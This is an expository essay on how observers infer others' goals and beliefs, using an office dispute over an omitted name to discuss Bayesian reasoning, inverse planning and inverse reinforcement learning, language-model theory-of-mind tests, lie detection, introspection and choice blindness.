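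Even if Quine is right about indeterminacy, some answers are still wrong. His linguists could not choose between rabbits and rabbit-parts, but a third linguist who translated "Gavagai" as "Lo, an owl" would have been wrong, because the speaker said no when he saw an owl. Paul Churchland goes further and expects neuroscience to replace all talk of beliefs and desires with something better. If he is right and intentions do not exist, Ben's accusation is false whatever Ann did.

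Dennett attributes to Richard Rorty the view that the patterns we find in each other's behaviour are only in the eyes of the beholders. Of the possible views, this one probably leaves Ben the least room for error. Someone who held it might say that explaining people by their beliefs and desires seems to work only because we all encourage one another to think so. Dennett answers that astrologers encourage one another too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns they see. Ben can also use his accusation to make a prediction. If Ann meant to make him look unimportant, she will probably be slow to send out a corrected copy, but he may find that she has already sent one.

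## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

If Ann corrects the report at once, how far Ben should change his mind depends on how likely she was to do so if he is right, how likely if he is wrong, and how confident he was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines the three:

P(goal | act) = P(act | goal) × P(goal) / P(act)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability an observer gives to the goal before seeing the act. P(act | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that Ann would act this way if she had the goal. P(act) is the probability that she would act this way whatever her goal. P(goal | act) is the *posterior*, the probability the observer should give to the goal after seeing the act.

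### The missing name in figures

Suppose Clare, who has always found Ann friendly, gives a prior of 0.05 to the hypothesis that Ann wants to slight Ben. Clare thinks Ann would leave his name off with probability 0.6 if she wanted to slight him, and with probability 0.05 if she didn't, since people forget things. The probability that Ann wants to slight Ben and leaves his name off is then 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The probability that she doesn't want to slight him and leaves it off is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Ann did leave it off, so Clare's posterior probability that Ann wants to slight Ben is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0475), or about 0.39.

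Ben thinks Ann has been cool towards him for months, so he starts with a probability of 0.2 that she has the wish. He agrees with Clare about how Ann would behave with the wish and without it. His posterior probability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75.

Then someone tells Ann about the missing name, and she restores it at once. Ben and Clare agree that, given that she had left it off, she would do this with probability 0.2 if she had the wish and 0.9 if she didn't.

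| Probability that Ann wishes to slight Ben | Clare | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After she leaves his name off | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| After she restores it at once | 0.12 | 0.40 |

After the omission, Clare thinks Ann probably had no such wish and Ben thinks she probably did. They have seen the same document and neither has made a mistake in reasoning, so they disagree only because they started from different priors. A prior can itself be unreasonable, though. Ben's 0.2 may reflect months of careful observation or an old grudge.

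The omission also moved them further apart, from a gap of 0.15 to one of 0.36, and the correction narrowed the gap only to 0.28. Evidence that both interpret in the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so Ben's odds stay 4.75 times Clare's. This ratio matters less as evidence accumulates in one direction. If Ann did one more thing that, like restoring the name, was 4.5 times as likely without the wish as with it, Clare would be at 0.03 and Ben at 0.13, and they would have little left to disagree about.

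Even after Ann's prompt correction, both should be somewhat more suspicious of her than they were before the report. The omission was 12 times as likely with the wish as without it, which outweighs the factor of 4.5 in her favour from the correction.

All this assumes that they agree about the likelihoods. Ben might say that a spiteful Ann would restore the name at once to hide her motive, and raise the probability of this from 0.2 to 0.8. The correction then lowers his probability that she is spiteful only from 0.75 to 0.73. But he can no longer treat a delay as strong evidence of spite, because it would be only twice as likely with the wish as without it, down from eight times on his original figures.

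The figures also give the probability that Ann wished to slight Ben, but he accuses her of doing it intentionally. Davidson's account of acting for a reason implies that she could have had the wish and still left his name off by accident. Suppose she would have forgotten it one time in twenty anyway, and the wish explains the rest of the 0.6. Then, before the correction, the probability that she left the name off *because* of the wish was about 0.35 for Clare and 0.69 for Ben.

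### One act, many pairs of goal and belief

Ann's goal is the only unknown in the calculation, but how she would pursue a goal depends on what she believes. Suppose she wants either to please Ben or to slight him, and believes either that he wants the credit or that he wants to stay anonymous.

| | She believes he wants the credit | She believes he wants to stay anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to please him | She puts his name on | She leaves it off |
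| She wants to slight him | She leaves it off | She puts it on |

When Ben sees that his name is missing, he can rule out two of the four combinations of goal and belief, but both goals and both beliefs are still possible. If he finds out what Ann believed, he can work out her goal, and vice versa. Davidson's interpreter had the same difficulty with a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of the stranger's words. Real cases are more complicated, because Ann might have had many other goals and might not have thought about Ben at all.

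Ben therefore needs evidence about her beliefs that does not depend on guessing her goal. He can start with what she had a chance to see or hear. If she replied to an email in which he asked for his name on the cover, she probably knew he wanted the credit, which makes the kind explanation much less likely.

Babies seem to reason in a similar but simpler way. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed infants aged six to twelve months animations of moving shapes. The infants could infer a shape's movement, goal or surroundings from the other two. Gergely and Csibra argued that infants expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal through its actual surroundings. They did not conclude that infants understand beliefs.

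### Inverse planning

Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihoods, and Clare's 0.6 was a guess. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people estimate them by assuming that others are roughly rational. An observer works out how someone with each possible goal would plan to reach it, then reasons backwards from what the person did to the goal they probably had. The proposal is a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance.

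They tested it with mazes. In their model, each step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal: 1 for a step along a row or column, or for standing still, and √2 for a diagonal step. A perfectly rational agent would always take the cheapest route. The model's agent is only more likely to take a step the better the step is, and a parameter, β, sets how reliably it picks the best one. The probability of a whole path then gives the likelihood of each goal:

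P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one divides by the total for all the goals, as Clare did.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot, which they were told was an intelligent alien, moving through mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, their ratings depended on what the dot could have done as well as on what it did. When a solid wall stood in the way, a dot that went round it might equally well have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap that gave a short cut to B, people who saw the dot go round thought B less likely. Similarly, the missing name is stronger evidence against Ann if she could have added it with one click than if she would have had to order a new cover.

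Baker and his colleagues compared three versions of the model against a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards. They measured how closely each correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| | Judging the goal as the dot moves | Judging an earlier goal in retrospect | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
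| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The simple rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that the simple rule reached 0.96. The models and the rule made similar predictions for most of the animations. They differed mainly where the latest steps pointed equally towards A and B and only the earlier route favoured one of them. People took the earlier route into account, which the rule cannot do.

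The third experiment separates them better. 23 people saw up to four complete paths and then predicted which way the dot would go from a new starting point. One can explain any path perfectly by supposing enough stops along the way, or every wobble in a commuter's walk home by inventing an errand. Under Bayes' rule, such explanations are less probable if complicated goals have lower priors. A small detour is then more likely to be a wobble, but a long one, or one that the commuter makes from several different starting points, suggests that she is going to a shop. People's predictions followed this pattern closely. The same reasoning supports Jonathan Bennett's advice to look for a goal that unifies several episodes. If Ben invents a separate motive for each thing Ann has done to him, his explanations won't help him predict what she will do next.

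These correlations measure how well the model matches what people think, not how often people are right. The dots had no goals to be right about. The experimenters had also told people that the dots were agents, and in the first two experiments they had marked the possible goals on the screen. Nobody in the office has a list of Ann's possible goals. The version of the model that matched people best differed between experiments, but in each one it was also the version that made the observed paths most probable. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen.

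The model also leaves out belief. It assumes that the agent knows the whole maze, so it could not represent Ann's belief that Ben wants to be anonymous. Baker and his colleagues sketched how to infer beliefs and goals together but left the work for later, partly because planning with incomplete information is very hard to compute. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to agents whose goals concern other agents, which is closer to Ann and Ben's situation in the office. An observer has to work out, for example, whether one agent is helping another up a hill or hindering it. To tell whether Ann is hindering Ben, an observer must have some idea of what Ben wants as well.

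### Many goals for the same behaviour

Computer scientists study a more general version of the problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation, and a *policy* describes how the agent acts in each situation. The task is to work out the reward function from the policy. Knowing the reward function would let an observer predict what the agent would do if its circumstances changed, which a record of its habits alone would not.

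Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer who knows an agent's whole policy, and knows that it is optimal for the agent's goals, usually still can't tell what those goals are, because many reward functions would make the same policy optimal. For example, if every action has a reward of zero, the agent has nothing to gain or lose, so any policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero-reward answer, but other reward functions that it rejects also fit the evidence.

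Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit, for an agent that usually but not always chooses well, like the dot in the maze. Take any function v that assigns a number to each situation. The following reward function will produce the observed policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent does a in situation s, λ measures how random its choices are, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much it cares about the future. E[v(s′)] is the average value of v in the situations that may follow. Since v can be anything, there are infinitely many answers. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers,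 and ten remain free.

The observer cannot tell how much an agent does something for its own sake and how much for its consequences. If Ann always does what her manager asks, she may enjoy pleasing him or she may be hoping for a promotion.

Changing the circumstances can separate these. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice, by watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of concern for the future. If Ann's company abolished promotions, for example, her colleagues could see whether she kept pleasing the manager. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who can choose the environments. If the choice is unrestricted, the observer can learn as much about the reward as is theoretically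 possible, and needs surprisingly few experiments.

An observer may also be able to compare several agents who want the same thing in different environments, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. The paper also includes a negative result for environments where something changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, if Ann likes sunny days, her choices about report covers won't reveal it, because nothing she does affects the weather.

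Ben could use these results to decide what evidence to look for. He would learn less from five more reports prepared under the same manager and deadlines than from one prepared under a different manager and different deadlines. But in an office he has few chances to change these conditions, and the results assume he already knows how rational Ann is.

### Telling goals from irrationality

Ann left out a name she could easily have included. Either she wanted it left out or she made a mistake, and everyone in the office is arguing about which. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can never settle a question of this kind.

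We can divide an agent into a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and wants to infer both R and p from it. Suppose Ann faces just two choices: whether to leave Ben's name off, and whether to restore it when someone tells her. She leaves it off and then restores it. Here are three very different Anns who all do this.

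| | Reward for leaving it off, and for putting it on | Reward for restoring it, and for refusing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | She takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | She takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | She leaves it off and restores it, whatever the rewards |

The rational Ann wants to do exactly what she does. The anti-rational Ann wants the opposite and always fails to get it, and the third wants nothing. One can construct all three for any policy, however complicated, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

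The anti-rational case has a more troubling version. For any planner p, define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. If −p is given the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel, and it produces the same policy as p does with R. Suppose Ann wants Ben to have the credit and is a little forgetful. We can also describe an Ann who wants him not to have it, but who bungles this so consistently that she always behaves exactly like the real one.

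Observing the agent in varied environments no longer helps, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Asking Ann would not help either, since her answer is just more behaviour, and the anti-rational Ann would give the same answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann's most surprising claim is that the anti-rational Ann is not a needlessly complicated hypothesis, though most people would say it is. They measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a planner and reward function into their opposites takes only a couple of minus signs, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the original. The three Anns in the table are even simpler, because they contain hardly anything beyond the information needed to generate the policy, which every hypothesis that fits must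 contain.

A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to get such details right, which makes it longer than some absurd explanations of the same behaviour. Someone who simply prefers the shortest explanation will therefore tend to prefer an absurd one.

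This last step is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are more complex, but they present this as a conjecture. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the true account of Ann was the shortest. Their argument that simplicity can't distinguish a pair from its opposite is stronger, because it requires only a language in which a minus sign is easy to write.

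There may still be a fact about what Ann wants. The observer in the theorem, like Quine's linguists, has only behaviour to go on, and a realist about attitudes can say that the rational and anti-rational Anns would differ inside. But the theorem does show that the observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as behaving rationally and which goals people are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people judge one another's irrationality all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity looks like one of them.

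Clare and Ben both made this sort of assumption when they set the chance of an innocent omission at 0.05. If Ann is so careless that the chance is 0.3, Clare's posterior before the correction falls from 0.39 to about 0.10, and Ben's from 0.75 to 0.33. They can estimate this chance from how often she forgets other people's names, but only if they assume that those omissions were not slights too.

People don't share all their normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two colleagues with different ideas of what a sensible person would do may therefore keep disagreeing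 about Ann even if they start from the same prior and see the same evidence.

Researchers have made progress by assuming that people are irrational only in certain known ways. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose a woman buys a doughnut whenever she passes the bakery, but takes a longer way home to avoid it. Her behaviour would be puzzling if she were fully rational, but an observer who knows that people give in to nearby temptations can infer that, on reflection, she would rather not eat doughnuts. The inference depends on having the right list of biases. An observer who leaves one out may mistake a failing for a preference, as Ben would if he left out forgetfulness.

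### Language models as judges of people

The programs that do these calculations work with mazes and short lists of goals. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can process an account of the office quarrel in ordinary English and produce an opinion on what Ann was thinking. They are trained on large amounts of text, much of it by people explaining what other people think and want. Some researchers held that the models had developed what psychologists call *theory of mind*, an ability to infer mental states, as a by-product of this training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, others soon disputed the strong form of this claim.

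Much of the argument concerns tests that psychologists designed for children. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes research in which models such as GPT-4 passed a standard version about what one person thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when the researchers reworded or altered it.

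In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories so that the character would no longer hold the false belief. For example, someone who cannot see into a bag may believe a misleading label, but if the bag is transparent, she can see what is in it. Models often still attributed the false belief to the character, which suggests that they had been matching a familiar story rather than following what the character could see.

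Later researchers found that many such errors came from the models' poor understanding of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A model trained only on text, for example, may not infer that a person holding a transparent bag can see inside it. A wrong answer therefore has more than one possible explanation, as does the missing name in Ann's case.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2025), which appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience*, claims a much better result on questions about beliefs about beliefs. But a right answer can be as ambiguous as a wrong one, because a model may have read hundreds of discussions of the Sally-Anne test, while a four-year-old who passes it probably has not. *Agentic Large Language Models*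 treats this as a problem of *construct validity*, whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Even if a newer model passed every variant that Ullman tried, critics could still ask what the passes showed.

Researchers have responded by making the tests less like the originals. TMGBench and EgoSocialArena, both from 2024, use situations modelled on games, in which players have different information or try to double-bluff each other. ToMATO has language models play characters in a conversation and state each character's private thoughts before it speaks. Researchers can then compare these stated beliefs, desires and intentions with what another model infers from the conversation. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly with false beliefs.

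*CoMMET* (2026) tests models that process more than text, and *OmniToM* (2026) focuses on whether a model explicitly represents who believes what. *EnactToM* (2026) tests how agents act in simulated surroundings, rather than how they answer questions. The test in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) draws on Schelling points, the choices that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose them too.

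Some critics think that better stories will not be enough. Matthew Riemer and colleagues titled their 2025 position paper *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*. At a workshop in Singapore in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests (proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, *ToM4AI 2026*, 2026). He argued that the core of theory of mind is working out what a particular individual is like and how that will show in different contexts. A story about Sally's marble hardly tests this, because it makes no difference what Sally is like.

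The editors add that researchers disagree about what they are trying to build. Psychologists study people's biases to learn how the mind works, while engineers usually regard a bias as a fault to correct. A model that judged Ann without her colleagues' biases might be more accurate but worse at predicting what they will conclude about her. If a test uses human answers as the standard, a high score could mean only that the model makes the same mistakes as people.

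Most of these tests also have known correct answers because somebody invented the characters, as the experimenters did in the studies of jurors. Outside the laboratory, a person may be able to correct a machine that has misjudged them. In the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, a program that had introduced students on an online master's course to one another for ten semesters and served more than 11,000 users. SAMI might read "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul" and wrongly conclude that the student lives in Seoul. Users often asked for such mistakes to be corrected, and Kim and colleagues designed a way for the program to trace its mistake and explain the change.

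That works because the student knows where she lives and has no reason to lie about it. If a model concluded that Ann had meant to slight Ben, Ann would presumably object, but the model could judge no better than Clare whether to believe her. A more useful test, based on Bird's proposal, would be to give a model a record of Ann's last five projects, ask what she will do when her manager tells her to put Ben's name first, and then see what she does.

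## How accurately people judge others' minds and their own

Waiting to see what Ann does next would test a judgement of her without relying on her word. Most studies of how well people read one another do rely on the person's word, because researchers need a measure of what the person really thought and rarely have a better one. By that standard, Ben is wrong in the office quarrel, because Ann reports that she forgot.

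Self-reports are a more reasonable standard than this suggests. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley argue that what people say about their conscious beliefs and attitudes is the best predictor of what they do. If you want to know whether your wife would rather spend a weekend in London or Paris, it is hard to think of a better standard than her answer. The paper grants that self-reports are sometimes inaccurate, such as when people explain their own mental processes or when some answers are much more acceptable than others. Ann's answer falls under both exceptions, because she is explaining why something happened and one possible explanation would get her into trouble.

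Some researchers don't need self-reports. In studies of lying, the experimenter tells people when to lie and so knows which statements are false. Other researchers have used a poorer standard, their own opinion. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to pick out generous partners for a game. The partners were imaginary, and an answer counted as right if it matched the experimenters' view of them.

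### Strangers and friends

The psychologist William Ickes studies what he calls *empathic accuracy*, or how well one person can infer the specific content of another's thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* credits his work with helping to revive a field that problems of method had held back for decades.

In his usual experiment, a camera records two people talking. Judith Hall describes how each person afterwards watches the tape alone and notes the thoughts and feelings they remember having. Each then watches it again and guesses what the other was thinking or feeling at the moments the other had noted. Raters compare each guess with what the other person wrote and give it two points if the content is essentially the same, one if it is similar and none if it is different.

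Strangers typically earn about 20% of the possible points, and close friends and married couples seldom earn more than about 35%. These scores are better than they sound, because it is hard to guess a single passing thought from an unlimited range, whereas Ben only has to choose among a few explanations. But the method may also inflate the scores, since anyone who had a spiteful thought during the conversation can leave it out of the report.

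Ickes and a colleague studied why male friends were better than male strangers at inferring each other's thoughts. The friends talked more and were more alike in how sociable they were, but neither difference explained their advantage. It came mainly from knowing about each other's lives, which helped them follow thoughts about events in another place or time. Ben has a similar advantage over an outsider because he knows what happened on the last project and what the manager is like.

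Empathy does not always seem to make people better judges of what others feel. In *It Takes Two*, people who tended to share others' emotions judged those emotions more accurately only when the other person was expressive. If Ann shows little of what she feels, Ben may understand her no better for being empathetic.

### Telling whether someone is lying

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% usually expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

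People judge a liar to be lying 47% of the time and an honest person to be lying 39% of the time, so the impression that Ann is lying is only about 1.2 times as likely if she is lying as if she is honest. Suppose a colleague thinks there is an even chance that she is lying, then watches her deny everything and gets the impression that she is lying. By Bayes' rule, the colleague's probability that she is lying should rise from 0.50 to about 0.55.

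Finding a better judge would not help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that individuals differed little in their ability to detect lies. The best judge scored about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if everyone had guessed, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. DePaulo and colleagues had earlier reviewed 158 possible signs of lying and found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak. Maria Hartwig and Bond compared the two explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that the lack of good signs was the main reason. If they are right, teaching people what to look for would make little difference.

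Bond and DePaulo also think that people apply a double standard. They regard their own lies as small and practical, but they imagine other liars as anxious and ashamed, and they look for signs of those feelings. An honest person who badly wants others to believe her may show the same signs. Ann has good reason to be nervous when Ben confronts her, whether or not she forgot.

These results concern brief encounters between strangers, so they don't show that Ben could never catch Ann in a lie. But outside the laboratory, people seem to catch liars mostly through evidence other than their behavior. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. Ben would probably learn more from the edit history of Ann's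 file than from watching her face.

### Mistakes that lean one way

People tend to overestimate how well others can see what is going on inside them, an error that Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec described in 1998 as the *illusion of transparency*. In one of their experiments, one player in each round of a game secretly lied. The liars expected about half of the other players to identify them, but only about a quarter did, which was not much better than guessing. In another, people tried to keep a straight face while tasting several drinks, one of them disgusting, and overestimated how many observers could tell which one it was.

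If Ann is innocent, she may therefore think her innocence is obvious and say only "I forgot", not realising how little evidence Ben has. Ben may likewise think Ann can see how hurt he is, and take her cheerfulness the next day for indifference.

Email makes it harder to judge what someone intends. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues had students send each other statements that were either serious or sarcastic. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone nearly 80% of the time. Partners who heard the statements recognised it about three-quarters of the time, but those who read them did so only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggested that a sender "hears" the intended tone while writing and finds it hard to imagine the message without it. If Ann emails Ben "Sorry, can't believe I did that!", he may read it as mockery.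 Other experiments have found that speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them even when the two share no language.

Readers and observers then use their expectations to interpret what is ambiguous. Epley and Kruger (2005) give an example from American football. The same hard tackle may look like unnecessary roughness from a player in a black uniform and like a legitimate hit from one in aqua, because of a stereotype that bad guys wear black. The uniform doesn't affect how people see a kick that goes between the posts, which needs no interpretation. In the office, Ben's expectations can affect what he thinks the absence of his name from the cover means, but not whether it is there.

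Some people tend to interpret others' actions as hostile. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Kenneth Dodge arranged for schoolboys to suffer a setback and believe that another boy had caused it. When the other boy's intention was clear, whether hostile or not, aggressive and non-aggressive boys reacted alike. When it was ambiguous, the aggressive boys reacted as if he had meant harm and the others as if he hadn't. A 2002 meta-analysis of 41 studies found a modest correlation, about 0.17, between children's tendency to attribute hostile intent and their aggression.

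People in these studies interpreted the same act differently, but the studies don't show who was wrong, because the experimenters made the act ambiguous on purpose. A boy whose classmates often push him around may have good reason to expect hostility, just as Ben may have good reason for his prior of 0.2. But Ben is also the injured party, and the story of the chairman and the environment suggests that a bad outcome can make people more willing to call an act intentional.

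### Imagining and asking

People often advise someone in Ben's position to imagine himself in Ann's place. Eyal and colleagues described some tests of understanding others to 336 people and asked whether taking the other person's perspective would improve accuracy. About two-thirds thought it would. In 24 experiments, the researchers then tested people on tasks such as reading emotions in faces, telling fake smiles from real ones, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Perspective-taking did not reliably help with any of the tasks, and overall it made people slightly less accurate.

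Trying to take another person's perspective did make people rely less on their own opinions, but Eyal and colleagues stress that this is different from becoming more accurate. Husbands and wives, for example, tend to agree about a lot. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, they would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their own were the same. Ben can stop asking what he would have meant by leaving off a name and still have no better idea of what Ann meant.

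For their last experiment, the researchers recruited 104 couples. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some of the predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What people did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
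|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in their partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking was clearly the best method, although people who asked about only half the statements did no better than usual on the other half. Everyone was overconfident, and people's estimates of how many answers they had right barely predicted how many they did. In a later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, Epley and Eyal also recommend asking as the most widely effective method, but conclude that people are largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works.

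The experiment was bound to favour asking, since a prediction counted as right if it matched what the partner reported a few minutes later. It shows that asking is a good way to find out what people will say about themselves when they have no reason to lie. Ben has already asked Ann and wants to know whether to believe her, which depends on her honesty and on how well she knows her own mind.

### Whether Ann knows why

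Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. All four were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers raised the possibility.

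Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking inward. As evidence, they noted that observers who had only heard about some of the experiments guessed the same causes as the participants, including the same wrong ones. If Ann says that she left Ben's name off because she was in a hurry, she may only be saying what anyone would guess about a person in a hurry.

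Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report. An outline of the paper from California State University, Long Beach, quotes the psychologist George Mandler's view that in most such cases only the *products* of mental processes are available to us. But products and processes are not always easy to tell apart. If Ann remembers thinking "I'd better send this now", the thought is the product of one process and a step in another. The critics also objected to some of the statistics. When they reanalysed one experiment on how people judge others, they found evidence that participants did know what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also relied on unpublished data for what participants said about their reasons in an experiment with electric shocks and dummy pills.

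*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stockings study to discredit introspection have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. There is a good case for this. The position of the stockings was a cause of the shopper's choice, but it was not her reason, because she did not think that being on the right made them better. If she says she chose them for their softness, she may be reporting accurately what she thought, even though their position led her to think it. She could not have discovered the effect of position by introspection, and the researchers could see it only by comparing many shoppers.

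Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to and what she feels at the moment, and that she knows more than an observer does about her emotions, evaluations and plans. Their argument therefore casts little doubt on Ann's statement that she was planning to include Ben, but more on her statement that wanting the credit had nothing to do with her forgetting.

### Defending a choice one did not make

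Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included what people said afterwards.

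In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde might say he chose her for her dark hair. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work experimentally.

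Their 2006 paper was a reply to James Moore and Patrick Haggard. People in the experiment might have noticed the swap but kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the participants afterwards had ruled this out, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) casts doubt on this. In the first of its two experiments, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained what they had done and showed them all the pairs, they picked out 84% of the swaps and rarely picked pairs that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on average when they saw a wrong photograph and didn't mention it.

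Ten people did not mention any of the swaps. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted inventing reasons for choosing them. These eight knew which photographs they had chosen, but went along with the experimenter.

This does not show that everyone in the original experiment was doing the same. Eight swaps on a screen, with five seconds to look at each, are easier to notice than three by sleight of hand. Learning about the trick may also have helped people work out which pairs it had affected. Researchers who compared autistic and non-autistic participants in 2024 concluded that social pressure does not explain choice blindness. But in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.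 Perhaps they felt freer to speak up or trusted their own memory more.

It now seems likely that people can lose track of some choices, especially ones that don't matter to them, but less often than the original figures suggest. The experiments also test what people say after someone has misled them about what they chose. They presumably knew which face they were pointing to when they made the choice.

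### Knowing an intention without observing it

Anscombe held that we know what we are intentionally doing *without observation*. Ann, for example, can say that she is typing a title page without watching her fingers. She can still be wrong, for instance if the keyboard is disconnected. But she knows what she is doing because she set out to do it, while an observer has to learn it from what happens. Anscombe thought we also know our intentions for the future in this way.

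The experiments on stockings and faces hardly bear on this claim. They show people making mistakes about causes, or about choices they have already made, while Anscombe was mainly concerned with what an agent knows as she acts. Her claim also gives Ann only limited support, because Ben is asking about last Friday and Ann has to remember what she intended then. Her memory may be better than Ben's guess, but she can lose it like any other memory.

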